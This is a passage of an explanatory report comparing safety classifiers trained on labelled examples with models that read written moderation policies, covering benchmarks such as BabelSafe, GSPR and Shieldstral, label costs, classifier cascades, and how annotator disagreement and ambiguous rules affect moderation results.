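Training on labelled examples tends to work better when good labels are plentiful, the policy is stable and incoming texts resemble the training data. A model that reads a written policy does better with a new category, a policy that changes often, or a kind of text that the labels don't cover. Some developers have recently combined the two by training models on examples from many policies and giving them the relevant policy each time they classify a text. The evidence is limited because few published tests compare both kinds of classifier on the same texts.

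### Building, using and updating the two kinds of classifier

To build a classifier from labels, the staff of the discussion site with the rule against threatening harassment would take these steps:

1. Write the rule and have annotators label several thousand posts under it. If real examples are scarce, a language model can write some from the policy, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers.
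2. Train a model on the posts and labels, without the text of the rule.
3. Use labelled posts that they kept out of training to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a post.

In use, this classifier receives only the post and returns a score.

To set up a policy-conditioned classifier, they would do the following:

1. Choose a model that its developers have already trained to apply written policies.
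2. Write the rule as a prompt.
3. Run the model on labelled posts and revise the wording where it makes mistakes.

A classifier that reads a written policy receives the rule along with the post, and moderators can check any reasoning it gives. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

Both methods need labels, but a model that reads a written policy needs them only for testing, so it needs far fewer. With 100 violations in the test set, a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of about four points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

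The methods differ most when the policy changes. Suppose the staff decide that a remark about where someone lives is a threat only if it also mentions harm. With a policy-conditioned classifier, they add a sentence to the policy and rerun their tests. With a classifier trained on labels, the remark about Dana's front door and every training post like it now have the wrong label, so the staff must find and relabel those posts, retrain the classifier and choose a new threshold. If they added a few new examples without correcting the old ones, the training labels would contradict each other.

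Staff must collect examples of a new category before they can train a classifier for it. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for emerging harms and for developers with too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk.

### OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI compared the two gpt-oss-safeguard models with the open models it built them from, its internal Safety Reasoner, and gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. The internal test measures multi-policy accuracy, which requires the right verdict under every policy. The other two tests use public datasets, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to an open-source chatbot.

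| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Extra training in applying policies raised the larger open model's multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points, but its F1 on the public sets by only about 2.5. Part of this difference arises because multi-policy accuracy requires every verdict to be right, so small gains on each policy compound. Model size made little difference. The 20b model tied with the 120b model on one public set and slightly outscored it on the other.

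All six models read a policy, so the table doesn't show how a classifier trained only on labels would do. OpenAI writes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples "can still perform better", and suggests training one for more complex risks. It makes a stronger claim in its user guide, that classifiers trained on thousands of examples will "likely perform better". OpenAI uses both kinds of classifier and had an interest in promoting the new one, which reads a policy, so the admission deserves some weight. But it publishes no figures for this comparison, so we don't know how large the gap is, which categories it holds for, or whether a builder needs three thousand labels or fifty thousand.

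According to the user guide, gpt-oss-safeguard did best in early testing with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, although it could give reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens. For developers with several categories, the guide recommends compressing each policy to 300–600 tokens, including one or two examples each of violations and permitted content. Each additional policy in the prompt reduces accuracy by a small but noticeable amount. These limits may not apply to other models, since the detailed Bluesky rules that Majumdar and colleagues tested were much longer and still helped.

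### A direct comparison in BabelSafe

Figures for the comparison that OpenAI left out can be drawn from another benchmark. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI, in 13 language settings. Some rules concern harmful content, and others concern conduct such as concealing that a text is AI-generated. Language models then wrote three main kinds of test item:

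- Seed queries are requests that break a rule, each paired with a slightly altered request that complies.
- Refined queries present the violation as a professional or bureaucratic request. The permitted ones mention the same harmful ideas but ask for something legitimate.
- Responses are answers to the refined queries, written to lie close to the boundary. The training data contain none of them.

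Zhao and colleagues trained two classifiers called BabelGuard. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and never receives a rule. They trained one version of it only on BabelSafe's 31,000 training items. The table compares that version with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which received the relevant rule with each item but had no training on BabelSafe.

| Classifier | F1, seed queries | F1, refined queries | F1, responses |
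|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-1.5B, labels only | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rule only | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The small model beat a model more than ten times its size on both kinds of query. On responses, which were not in its training data, it found only 14% of the violations, while gpt-oss-safeguard found 44%. The small model had learned from the labels to recognise forbidden requests, and this didn't carry over well to forbidden answers.

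The comparison probably overstates how well training on labels works, because the training and test queries cover the same rules and language models wrote both from the same templates. Zhao and colleagues looked for near-duplicates between the two sets and found none, but real users would phrase their requests less uniformly.

Labels collected for a different policy can be nearly useless. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.02 or less on all three kinds of item. It was built to detect a fixed list of harms, such as hate and violence, that doesn't include concealing that a text is AI-generated.

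Adding labels from other policies can make a classifier worse. When Zhao and colleagues added 50,000 items from two general safety datasets, the small model's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on seed queries and from 0.88 to 0.70 on refined ones. The larger BabelGuard, which has 7 billion parameters and can take written rules as input, stayed at 0.97 on seed queries and rose from 0.87 to 0.90 on refined ones. One likely reason is that a model that isn't given the policy can't separate labels by policy, so it learns a compromise between them. BabelGuard's size may also have helped. The added data improved the small model's average on six other benchmarks from 0.74 to 0.79, so the compromise is useful for a general filter.

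### How many labels a classifier needs

The number of labels needed depends heavily on which items are labelled. Suppose 1,000 posts are ranked by severity, and a classifier has to find the point at which they become violations. Labelling the middle post of the uncertain range halves that range each time, so ten labels are enough. Labelling ten posts at random would leave about 180 undecided on average. Real categories vary in many more ways than severity, so the reduction is usually smaller, but a model still learns more from labels near the boundary than from labels on obvious cases.

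Google Research applied this idea to unsafe advertisements in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025). Each round finds pairs of similar advertisements that the current model labels differently. The boundary must run between them, so experts label those pairs and the model trains on the results. Five or six rounds used about 250 to 450 expert labels, compared with about 100,000 crowd-worker labels in the ordinary method. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 55–65% higher after training this way than after training on the crowd labels. This is a relative gain, so an increase from 0.20 to 0.32 would count as 60%.

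The experiment reduced the number of labels by a factor of 220 to 400. The "10,000x" in the title refers to Google's production systems. The method changed both the choice of items and the people who labelled them, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. A site whose crowd labels are already accurate might gain less.

An earlier study expressed the value of a description as a number of labels. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned language models in two ways. In the first, a new output layer learns the categories from labels alone. In the second, a short prompt phrases the task in words, and the model learns to answer it. For any accuracy that both methods reach, one can compare the number of training examples that each needed. If N₁(a) is the number for the new output layer at accuracy a, and N₂(a) is the number for the prompt,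 then over the range from a low accuracy L to a high accuracy H:

prompt's worth = (1 / (H − L)) × ∫ [N₁(a) − N₂(a)] da, from L to H

Le Scao and Rush measured a prompt's worth by how many fewer labelled examples a model needed with the prompt than with an output layer. If the output layer always needed 500 examples and the prompt always needed 200, the prompt would be worth 300. They found that prompts were worth hundreds of examples on average, except on WiC, the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Prompts kept some advantage even on large datasets.

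These figures apply only loosely to safety policies. Le Scao and Rush used the best-performing prompt for each task, which favours prompts, and the prompts were short phrasings of ordinary language tasks. They also combined the prompt with training, so their result is evidence that a description helps a model learn from labels, not that it can replace them.

### Training a model on many policies

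Llama Guard, which Meta researchers released in 2023, was an early classifier of this kind built from a large language model. Its prompt lists the prohibited categories, but its developers used a fixed list in training. A model trained this way can learn the categories from the labels, so training does little to make it rely on the list.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, varied the list instead. They gathered 19 sets of categories containing 167 policies in all. Each training prompt includes a selection of policies from one set, always with the one that the text violates, and some prompts add the option "others". The model first learns from 1,383 worked explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then from reinforcement learning with this reward:

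reward = format × (α₁ × verdict + α₂ × category)

The verdict term is 1 if the model correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe", the category term is 1 if it names the right policy, and the two weights add up to 1. A model that gives the right verdict but names the wrong policy therefore earns only part of the reward. The format term falls to 0.5 for long-winded answers and to 0 for malformed ones.

Li and colleagues tested the models on four datasets with policies that were not in GSPR's training data. For comparison, they trained the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on the same training data with RSafe, an earlier method that keeps one fixed list of policies in the prompt. The table shows results averaged across the four datasets.

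| Model | Correct verdict | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.8% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without safety training | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B trained with RSafe (fixed list) | 91.8% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B trained with GSPR (varied lists) | 93.1% | 79.9% |

The verdicts hardly differ, partly because the harms in these datasets are familiar. One of the four datasets contains only harmful requests, so a model could get a perfect score on it by flagging everything. Category accuracy differs more. Training with a fixed list cut Qwen3-8B's category accuracy from 76.5% to 18.5%, while training with varied lists raised it by 3.4 points. For this model, GSPR's main benefit was adding safety training without destroying an ability the model already had. The older Qwen2.5-7B had more room to improve, and GSPR raised its category accuracy from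 54.5% to 79.7%.

Most of GSPR's advantage over RSafe came from varying the policies. A version that varied them without rewarding the model for naming the right one still reached 72.2% with Qwen3-8B.

Another way to make a model attend to the policy is to train it on the same text with different questions. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer one yes-or-no question about each text or image. The threat to break Dana's legs would appear once with "Does this threaten violence?" and the answer "yes", and once with a question about religious hatred and the answer "no". The model can't get both right by recognising only that the text is unsafe. It produces one number for "yes" and another for "no", and its score is e^yes / (e^yes + e^no), with a threshold of 0.5.

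The training set has about 54.1 million samples, but not all are separate human judgments, because Calvi and colleagues turned each labelled text into several samples with different questions and repeated many with new phrasing. They also had a language model rewrite harmless texts to violate one category but not its nearest neighbour, which produced 4.4 million samples.

A second set of categories, with different names and boundaries, tested whether Shieldstral could apply new policies. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Most of the harms were not new, however, since 10 of the 12 broad groups had a loose counterpart in training.

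On a separate validation set, the model trained on public datasets alone had an F1 of 61.1% and found only 46% of the matching texts. Adding the generated contrasting samples raised F1 to 84.4%, and blending the model's parameters with those of two related models then raised it to 88.7%. These scores should be read against a high baseline. More than 60% of the validation items matched their question, so a model that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of about 77%, higher than the model trained on public datasets alone.

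### Rules withheld from training

BabelSafe provides the clearest test of unseen rules, because Zhao and colleagues measured the same model before and after it trained on those rules' examples. They withheld a random 10% of the rules, with all their examples, from the first stage of training for BabelGuard-7B. They then tested the model on the withheld rules, with and without the text of the rules in the prompt. In a second stage, they trained it on the withheld examples too. BabelGuard's headline scores are for the model after this second stage, so they don't measure performance on unseen rules.

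| BabelGuard-7B on the withheld rules | F1, seed queries | F1, refined queries | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wording, no training examples | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Wording only | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Wording and training examples | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The wording raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.17, and training on examples added another 0.08 to 0.14. The scores in the middle row are very close to those of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the whole benchmark (0.85, 0.84 and 0.61), so two quite different models did about equally well when they had to rely on the wording of unfamiliar rules.

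After training, labelled examples largely replaced the written rule for queries, but the rule remained useful for responses, which the labels didn't cover. Across all rules, removing the rule's wording from the trained model's prompt lowered F1 by only 0.02 on both kinds of query, but by 0.12 on responses. This fits the earlier comparison with the small model.

The withheld rules were partly familiar, because several of the European language settings draw on the EU AI Act. A rule withheld in Italian may have had a close counterpart in Spanish that stayed in the training data. Zhao and colleagues regard entirely new regulatory frameworks as an open problem. They kept only items on which at least four of five language models agreed, which removed many of the ambiguous cases.

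### The cost of running a classifier and changing its policy

Classifiers that reason about a policy are much slower. Zhao and colleagues timed several classifiers on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Averaged over all their benchmarks, BabelGuard-1.5B took 0.055 seconds per item, BabelGuard-7B took 1.46 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took 13.3. At these speeds, a site with a million posts a day would need less than one processor for BabelGuard-1.5B and about 154 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Software designed for large-scale use would reduce both numbers.

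Much of the delay comes from generating long reasoning, but a model can read a policy without it. Shieldstral needs only one output token. Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 78 words after GSPR training, compared with 371 before.

Companies also save money by running the two kinds of classifier in sequence. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to find relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. If a filter that takes 0.055 seconds passes 2% of posts to a model that takes 13.3 seconds, the average time is about 0.32 seconds per post. The filter needs very high recall, because violations it misses never reach the second model. If the filter catches 98% of violations and the second model catches 90% of those, the two together catch 88%.

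Google reports a similar result in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Pairing probes with prompted classifiers gave the best accuracy while using little compute, and Google has deployed probes in Gemini to guard against misuse.

These combinations are somewhat harder to update than a policy-conditioned classifier alone. If a new rule covers content that the filter was trained to ignore, editing the second model's policy will have no effect until somebody retrains the filter.

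According to *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, changes to advertising policies force frequent retraining, so needing fewer labels saves money with every change. BabelGuard's second training stage suggests that retraining also needs few examples of the old rules. It combined examples of the new rules with only about five for each old rule, and the model then did equally well on both. A site could therefore edit the policy on the first day, collect labels while the new wording is in use, and train on them later. OpenAI does something similar but changes only the wording. It often launches a model under strict policies, spends heavily on Safety Reasoner to apply them, and adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

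The table below compares the options. The F1 scores are from BabelSafe and are listed for seed queries, refined queries and responses, in that order. The last column uses only the withheld rules, so small differences between columns mean little.

| | Trained on labels, no policy | Reads a policy it has not trained on | Reads a policy and has trained on examples of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | BabelGuard-1.5B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | BabelGuard-7B |
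| Labels needed for a new policy | Usually thousands, or a few hundred from experts in Google's experiment | Enough for a test set | Examples of each new rule, and a few of each old one |
| Seconds per item | 0.055 | 13.3 | 1.46 |
| Changing the policy | Relabel and retrain | Edit the text and test it | Edit the text and test it, then retrain for higher accuracy |
| F1 | 0.95, 0.88, 0.24 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.61 | 0.97, 0.90, 0.67 |

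## What happens on ambiguous cases?

Both written rubrics and examples become less reliable on ambiguous cases, and the remedy depends on why careful judges disagree. Clearer wording or a few well-chosen examples can settle what a word means, but they can't supply facts that a post leaves out or make people with different values agree. Published scores often don't reflect this problem because many researchers remove disputed items before testing a classifier.

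### Four sources of disagreement

Two moderators who read the rule against threatening harassment may label the same post differently. The table lists four possible reasons, each with an example post.

| Source | Post | Why moderators might disagree | Could a better description fix it? | Could more examples fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "Next time I see you, Dana, you're getting a slap." | The rule forbids "serious" harm without saying how serious | Yes | Yes, if they lie near the boundary |
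| Missing context | "Lovely new front door, Dana. See you soon." | The post doesn't reveal whether a stranger or a neighbour wrote it | No, though it can set a default | No |
| Differing values | Dana writes, "Come near my house again, Sam, and I'll break your nose." | Some people think that a victim may threaten back | It can impose an answer | They can impose an answer |
| Plain error | "Sam wrote to Dana, 'I'll break your legs.' I have reported him." | One moderator skims the post and misses the quotation | Slightly, if it is easier to read | Slightly, as practice |

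Vague wording is the easiest to fix. The staff could write that a slap counts as serious harm, or they could label the slap post as a violation. The sentence is quicker to write, but staff may not realize they need it until they see such a post, since people's criteria often change as they grade. The labeled post doesn't settle whether a shove counts too.

When a post is ambiguous because context is missing, a written description can only tell moderators what to assume. If the staff write "treat any remark about someone's home as a threat", moderators will judge remarks about someone's front door more consistently but no more accurately, because they will also delete a neighbour's compliment. To fix this, the staff would need to show the moderator or classifier who sent the post and what the two people had said before.

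Moderators' values would still differ even if they all understood the rule and knew all the facts. The rule as written forbids Dana's reply to Sam, but a moderator who permits it may understand the rule and think it unjust. The staff can require everyone to delete such posts, and most moderators would probably comply, but the staff would then be taking a side in a moral dispute.

A majority vote tends to cancel out moderators' individual mistakes. If each moderator mislabels 10% of posts, independently of the others, a majority of three will be wrong on only 2.8%. But when people disagree about what a word means or what a site should allow, a vote only shows which view is more popular.

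Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, but without a separate category for missing context. They recommend better training and quality control for errors, clearer policies for ambiguity, and deliberation about whose views to include when values differ. They also point out that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate. For example, a rule that a chatbot should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and clarifying it means deciding whose idea of brotherhood to adopt.

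### How scores hide disagreement

Suppose annotators agree on 800 of the 1,000 posts in a test set and disagree on the other 200. A classifier labels 90% of the agreed posts correctly and matches the majority label on 55% of the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is (720 + 110) / 1,000, or 83%. A study that drops the disputed posts would report 90%. A reader who saw only one of these figures wouldn't know that the classifier did little better than a coin toss on the disputed posts.

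Dropping disputed posts can also change which classifier looks best. A rival classifier that scored 88% on the agreed posts and 70% on the disputed ones would be 84.4% accurate overall, so it would score higher than the first classifier on the full set but lower on the reduced one.

Researchers often leave out ambiguous cases, as Çelebi and Penczynski did with their chat messages and Zhao and colleagues did with BabelSafe. Majumdar and colleagues instead included the near-moderated Bluesky posts.

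Keeping the disputed posts doesn't fully solve the problem, since the majority label may be little more than chance. If 60% of all moderators would call a post a violation, a random panel of five would have a majority for "violation" about 68% of the time, and two such panels would reach the same verdict only about 57% of the time. If all 200 disputed posts were like this one, a classifier that matched the majority on 55% of them would do nearly as well as a second panel of humans, and its low score would mostly be due to unstable labels.

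### Allowing raters to give more than one answer

The same problem affects judge models. The usual way to validate one is to collect several human ratings of each output, reduce them to a single "gold" label, and measure how often the judge agrees with it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this method fails when more than one rating is defensible. They propose asking each rater for a "response set", which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. For the remark about Dana's front door, a rater could select "violation", "permitted" or both.

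When raters must choose a single answer, those who consider both reasonable have to break the tie, and how they break it can decide the result. Suppose four of ten moderators think only "violation" is reasonable, two think only "permitted" is, and four accept both. If the last four lean towards deleting posts, the vote is 8 to 2 for "violation". If they lean towards leaving posts up, it is 6 to 4 for "permitted", even though the moderators' views of the post are the same.

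Guerdan and colleagues express this as an equation for each item:

forced choices = F × (E × θ)

Here θ is the share of raters who would endorse each response set if they worked carefully. The matrix E describes how errors change the sets raters actually select, and F describes how raters reduce a set to a single choice. In the example without errors, if f is the share of undecided moderators who choose "violation", the share of votes for "violation" is 0.4 + 0.4f, which can range from 40% to 80%.

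When two labels fit a post equally well, a judge model may choose between them differently from people. Its ratings can therefore differ from those of human raters even when it interprets the post the same way, or match theirs when it interprets the post differently. When Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models to rate toxicity in Civil Comments, a public set of online comments, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by their approach. They assess judges on practical measures, including how often a judge makes the same decision as human raters to allow or block an output and how far it misestimates the share of toxic outputs.

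A simple version of their proposal is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The equation also assumes that all raters of an item break ties in the same way, which is doubtful because some moderators are probably more cautious than others.

Response sets measure ambiguity without resolving it. In the example, 80% of moderators accept "violation" and 60% accept "permitted", but the site must still delete the post or leave it up. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff for such decisions as a matter of policy.

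### Asking about features or about the rule

Labels also depend on what annotators think their job is. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two approaches. Under the prescriptive approach, builders want all annotators to apply one standard, so they write detailed guidelines and treat disagreement as an error to correct. Under the descriptive approach, they want to learn what the annotators themselves believe, so they treat disagreement as information. Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing one approach explicitly. A site that wants to enforce its own rule needs prescriptive labels, because a classifier trained on descriptive ones will learn the prevailing opinion among the annotators, even where it conflicts with the rule.

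Even when there is an agreed rule, the form of the question matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, asked some people whether items had the features that a rule describes, and others whether the items broke the rule. The two groups produced different labels, and the answers about features implied more violations. Models trained on the two sets of labels differed as well. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the labels about features "descriptive", which is not what Röttger and colleagues mean by the word.)

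The warning to Dana about smoking suggests how this can happen. An annotator asked only whether the post addresses a particular person and whether it says she will come to serious harm will answer yes to both, so the post will count as a violation. An annotator asked whether the post breaks a rule against threatening harassment will probably say no, because people consider a rule's purpose when they apply it. Splitting a description into factual questions may therefore make labels more consistent but less accurate.

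### Working out which rule an annotator followed

A majority label doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Builders could ask them for reasons, but this takes time, and people often explain their own decisions inaccurately. Oesterling and colleagues instead use each annotator's existing labels to fit a small, readable model, which they call an annotator policy model. The method has four steps:

1. A language model lists concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition". For BeaverTails, a public dataset of labelled chatbot answers, this produced 483 concepts.
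2. Another model records which concepts appear in each text.
3. A simple model learns to predict the annotator's labels from the concepts. It is either a weighted sum with no negative weights or a rule of the form "unsafe if A and B, or if C".
4. Researchers compare annotators by listing the concepts or rules that one fitted model uses and another doesn't.

To test the method on a known difference, they prompted GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one condition and drugs as safe in another. The fitted models recovered the difference. They then fitted models to five language models' labels on part of BeaverTails. Accuracy on new texts was 71–83%, somewhat below the "over 80%" in the paper's abstract. Each pair of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the texts. But BeaverTails has no detailed labelling guidelines, so these rates may overstate how much the models would disagree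 under a written policy.

Oesterling and colleagues also studied human annotators with DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Comparing these people's fitted models with one fitted to experts' labels revealed three patterns:

- Some annotators judged the whole conversation, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. They marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful.
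- Some marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to a harmful remark. The experts considered these replies safe.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which the experts also considered safe.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the misunderstanding about what to judge as an error and the other two patterns as ambiguity in the policy. They also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replied kindly before turning to Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to call this unsafe. A majority vote would discard the minority view in such cases.

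The method needs no new labels, but researchers can't use it alone to identify the source of a disagreement. An annotator who thinks it's cowardly for a chatbot to change the subject would produce the same labels as one who reads the policy as requiring an objection. Researchers would probably have to talk to the annotators to find out whether the disagreement comes from ambiguity or a difference in values.

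### How much models disagree about the same rule

Written rules also leave room for language models to disagree. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned each of 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models into a requirement. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with every rule.

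For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, on more than 85%. One of the two requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other rights, and the other requires it to indicate a desire only for humanity's benefit.

These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is, because a single model out of five can break a consensus. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict on 13% of conversations, at least one would depart on about half of them. For that share to reach 85%, each model would have to depart on about 32%, which is a serious level of disagreement.

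To measure the size of a split, He and colleagues use entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of judges who reach each verdict. For five judges and two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split 4 to 1, and 0.97 when they split 3 to 2.

They tried two ways of reducing this disagreement, both modelled on legal practice. The first was to give the judges one of 12 instructions for interpreting a rule, based on principles that courts use to interpret statutes. For example, one instruction was to read the rule narrowly, according to its text, and another was to read it broadly, according to its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, entropy was highest or nearly highest when judges had none of these instructions. Which instructions helped depended on the rule. Many reduced disagreement about whether a response "minimizes assumptions about the user", but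 only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other way was to rewrite the rule. A small language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that reduced disagreement among 12 simulated interpreters, each the same judge model with a different interpretive instruction. The table shows average entropy on 5,000 new conversations for a different set of five rules, those that divided these interpreters most.

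| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Do not include content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
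| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Even the highest figure, 0.413, is about what would result if one of the 12 interpreters dissented every time. The rewriting removed most of this disagreement, but for at least three of the rules it seems to have done so partly by changing what they require. Judges may disagree about whether a soup recipe meets the original requirement, since it doesn't oppose torture, but they will all agree that it meets the new one, since it doesn't condone torture. A neutral account of the slave trade might also break the original rule and satisfy the new one.

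He and colleagues asked seven people to compare the versions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the revisions in the table. The researchers acknowledge that a ban on promoting torture differs from a duty to denounce it, although their discussion of this swaps the original and rewritten versions. They also accept that a more consistent rule doesn't necessarily match its author's intentions. For example, the discussion site's staff could end the dispute about Dana's front door by deleting "or implies" from their rule, but every moderator would then permit the post even if a stalker wrote it.

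### When the text lacks the context

Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for use among themselves. They are a good test of missing context because the same sentence can be affectionate or hateful depending on who wrote it.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Four of the systems were built for moderation, four were general-purpose language models, and one was Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier. Each system had to distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses, although for some of the moderation systems the researchers had to infer the classification from whether the post was flagged.

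The systems agreed poorly with the annotators' majority labels, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only two systems beat that, both with definitions added to their prompts. Results were worst for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly every kappa was negative. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers built it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, not hate speech on social media.

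Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made them worse for Llama 3.1 8B and WildChat's model. Chance and Chang also found that the models repeated words from the definitions when explaining both kinds of verdict, which suggests that the models used them without applying the distinction.

ShieldGemma is a Google model that scores text against a written policy. Adding a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 for recognising reclaimed use from 0.45 to 0.64, but always answering "reclaimed" would have scored 0.74. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The sentence therefore helped ShieldGemma separate the two slightly, but mostly made it more lenient.

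For the general-purpose models, the improvements may have come more from context than from definitions. The annotators had been told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, and only the longer prompt included this instruction. Testing the basic prompt with just this instruction added would show how much the definitions contributed.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt can't provide the contextual judgment this task needs. Their experiment is limited evidence for such a broad claim, since they tested models that were old by 2026 and didn't try examples or other wordings. But if the text doesn't show who wrote it, even a better model can only make a better guess. Chance and Chang suggest limiting automated decisions to categories that don't depend on the writer's identity and sending the rest to human reviewers.

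### Hart and the case for precedents

Philosophers of law have long argued that better drafting can't remove all ambiguity. H. L. A. Hart wrote in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general terms have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly apply to some cases but doubtfully to others. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but less clearly to a child's electric toy car.

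*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares AI models to judges, quotes two handicaps that Hart thought all rule-makers face. The first is "relative ignorance of fact", meaning that they can't foresee every situation. The second is "relative indeterminacy of aim", meaning that they haven't decided what they want in situations they have never considered. The staff of the discussion site may not have imagined that someone would post a drone photograph of Dana's bedroom window with no caption. If they didn't, they also haven't weighed her safety against other users' freedom to post photographs. A more detailed rule would require them to make that choice in advance, when they know least about it.

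Courts in common-law countries leave many ambiguous cases undecided until they arise, then treat each decision as a precedent for later cases. Caputo cites an old definition on which a precedent may serve as "an example or rule". The court's holding is the rule and the facts of the case are the example, although he warns that the two are hard to separate. A precedent is more informative than a labelled example alone because the court also explains which facts mattered.

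Precedents have the same weakness as other examples, since several rules may fit all the past decisions. Hart thought that a judge must then balance competing interests. Under a system of precedent, somebody still has to make this choice, but they can make it knowing the facts of a real case, and the system records their answer for later cases.

### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this idea into a procedure for people or language models:

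1. Retrieve past cases whose embeddings are close to that of the new case.
2. Decide, for each one, whether it is a precedent for the new case or doesn't apply because of some critical difference.
3. Combine the outcomes of the chosen precedents into a decision.

The study tested its method on decisions to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and on toxicity ratings by two demographic groups. The human experiments involved 95 people. The comparison decisions relied on the communities' written guidelines or on guidelines for rating toxicity.

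Four of the five groups made significantly more accurate decisions with precedents. The improvement was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for language models. Retrieving more cases usually helped.

The gains depended on making precedents binding. After choosing the precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which they could base on anything. Decisions derived directly from the precedents were significantly better than decisions based on guidelines, but participants' own verdicts were not.

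The comparison probably favours precedents somewhat, because the aim was to reproduce each group's existing standards, and past decisions reflect unwritten norms that guidelines omit. This is an advantage for a community that wants to treat like cases alike. But if moderators have been unfair to some users, following their decisions will continue the unfairness. Precedents also don't settle disputes between demographic groups, because a site that serves several groups must still choose whose past ratings to follow.

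### The objection that similarity needs a rule

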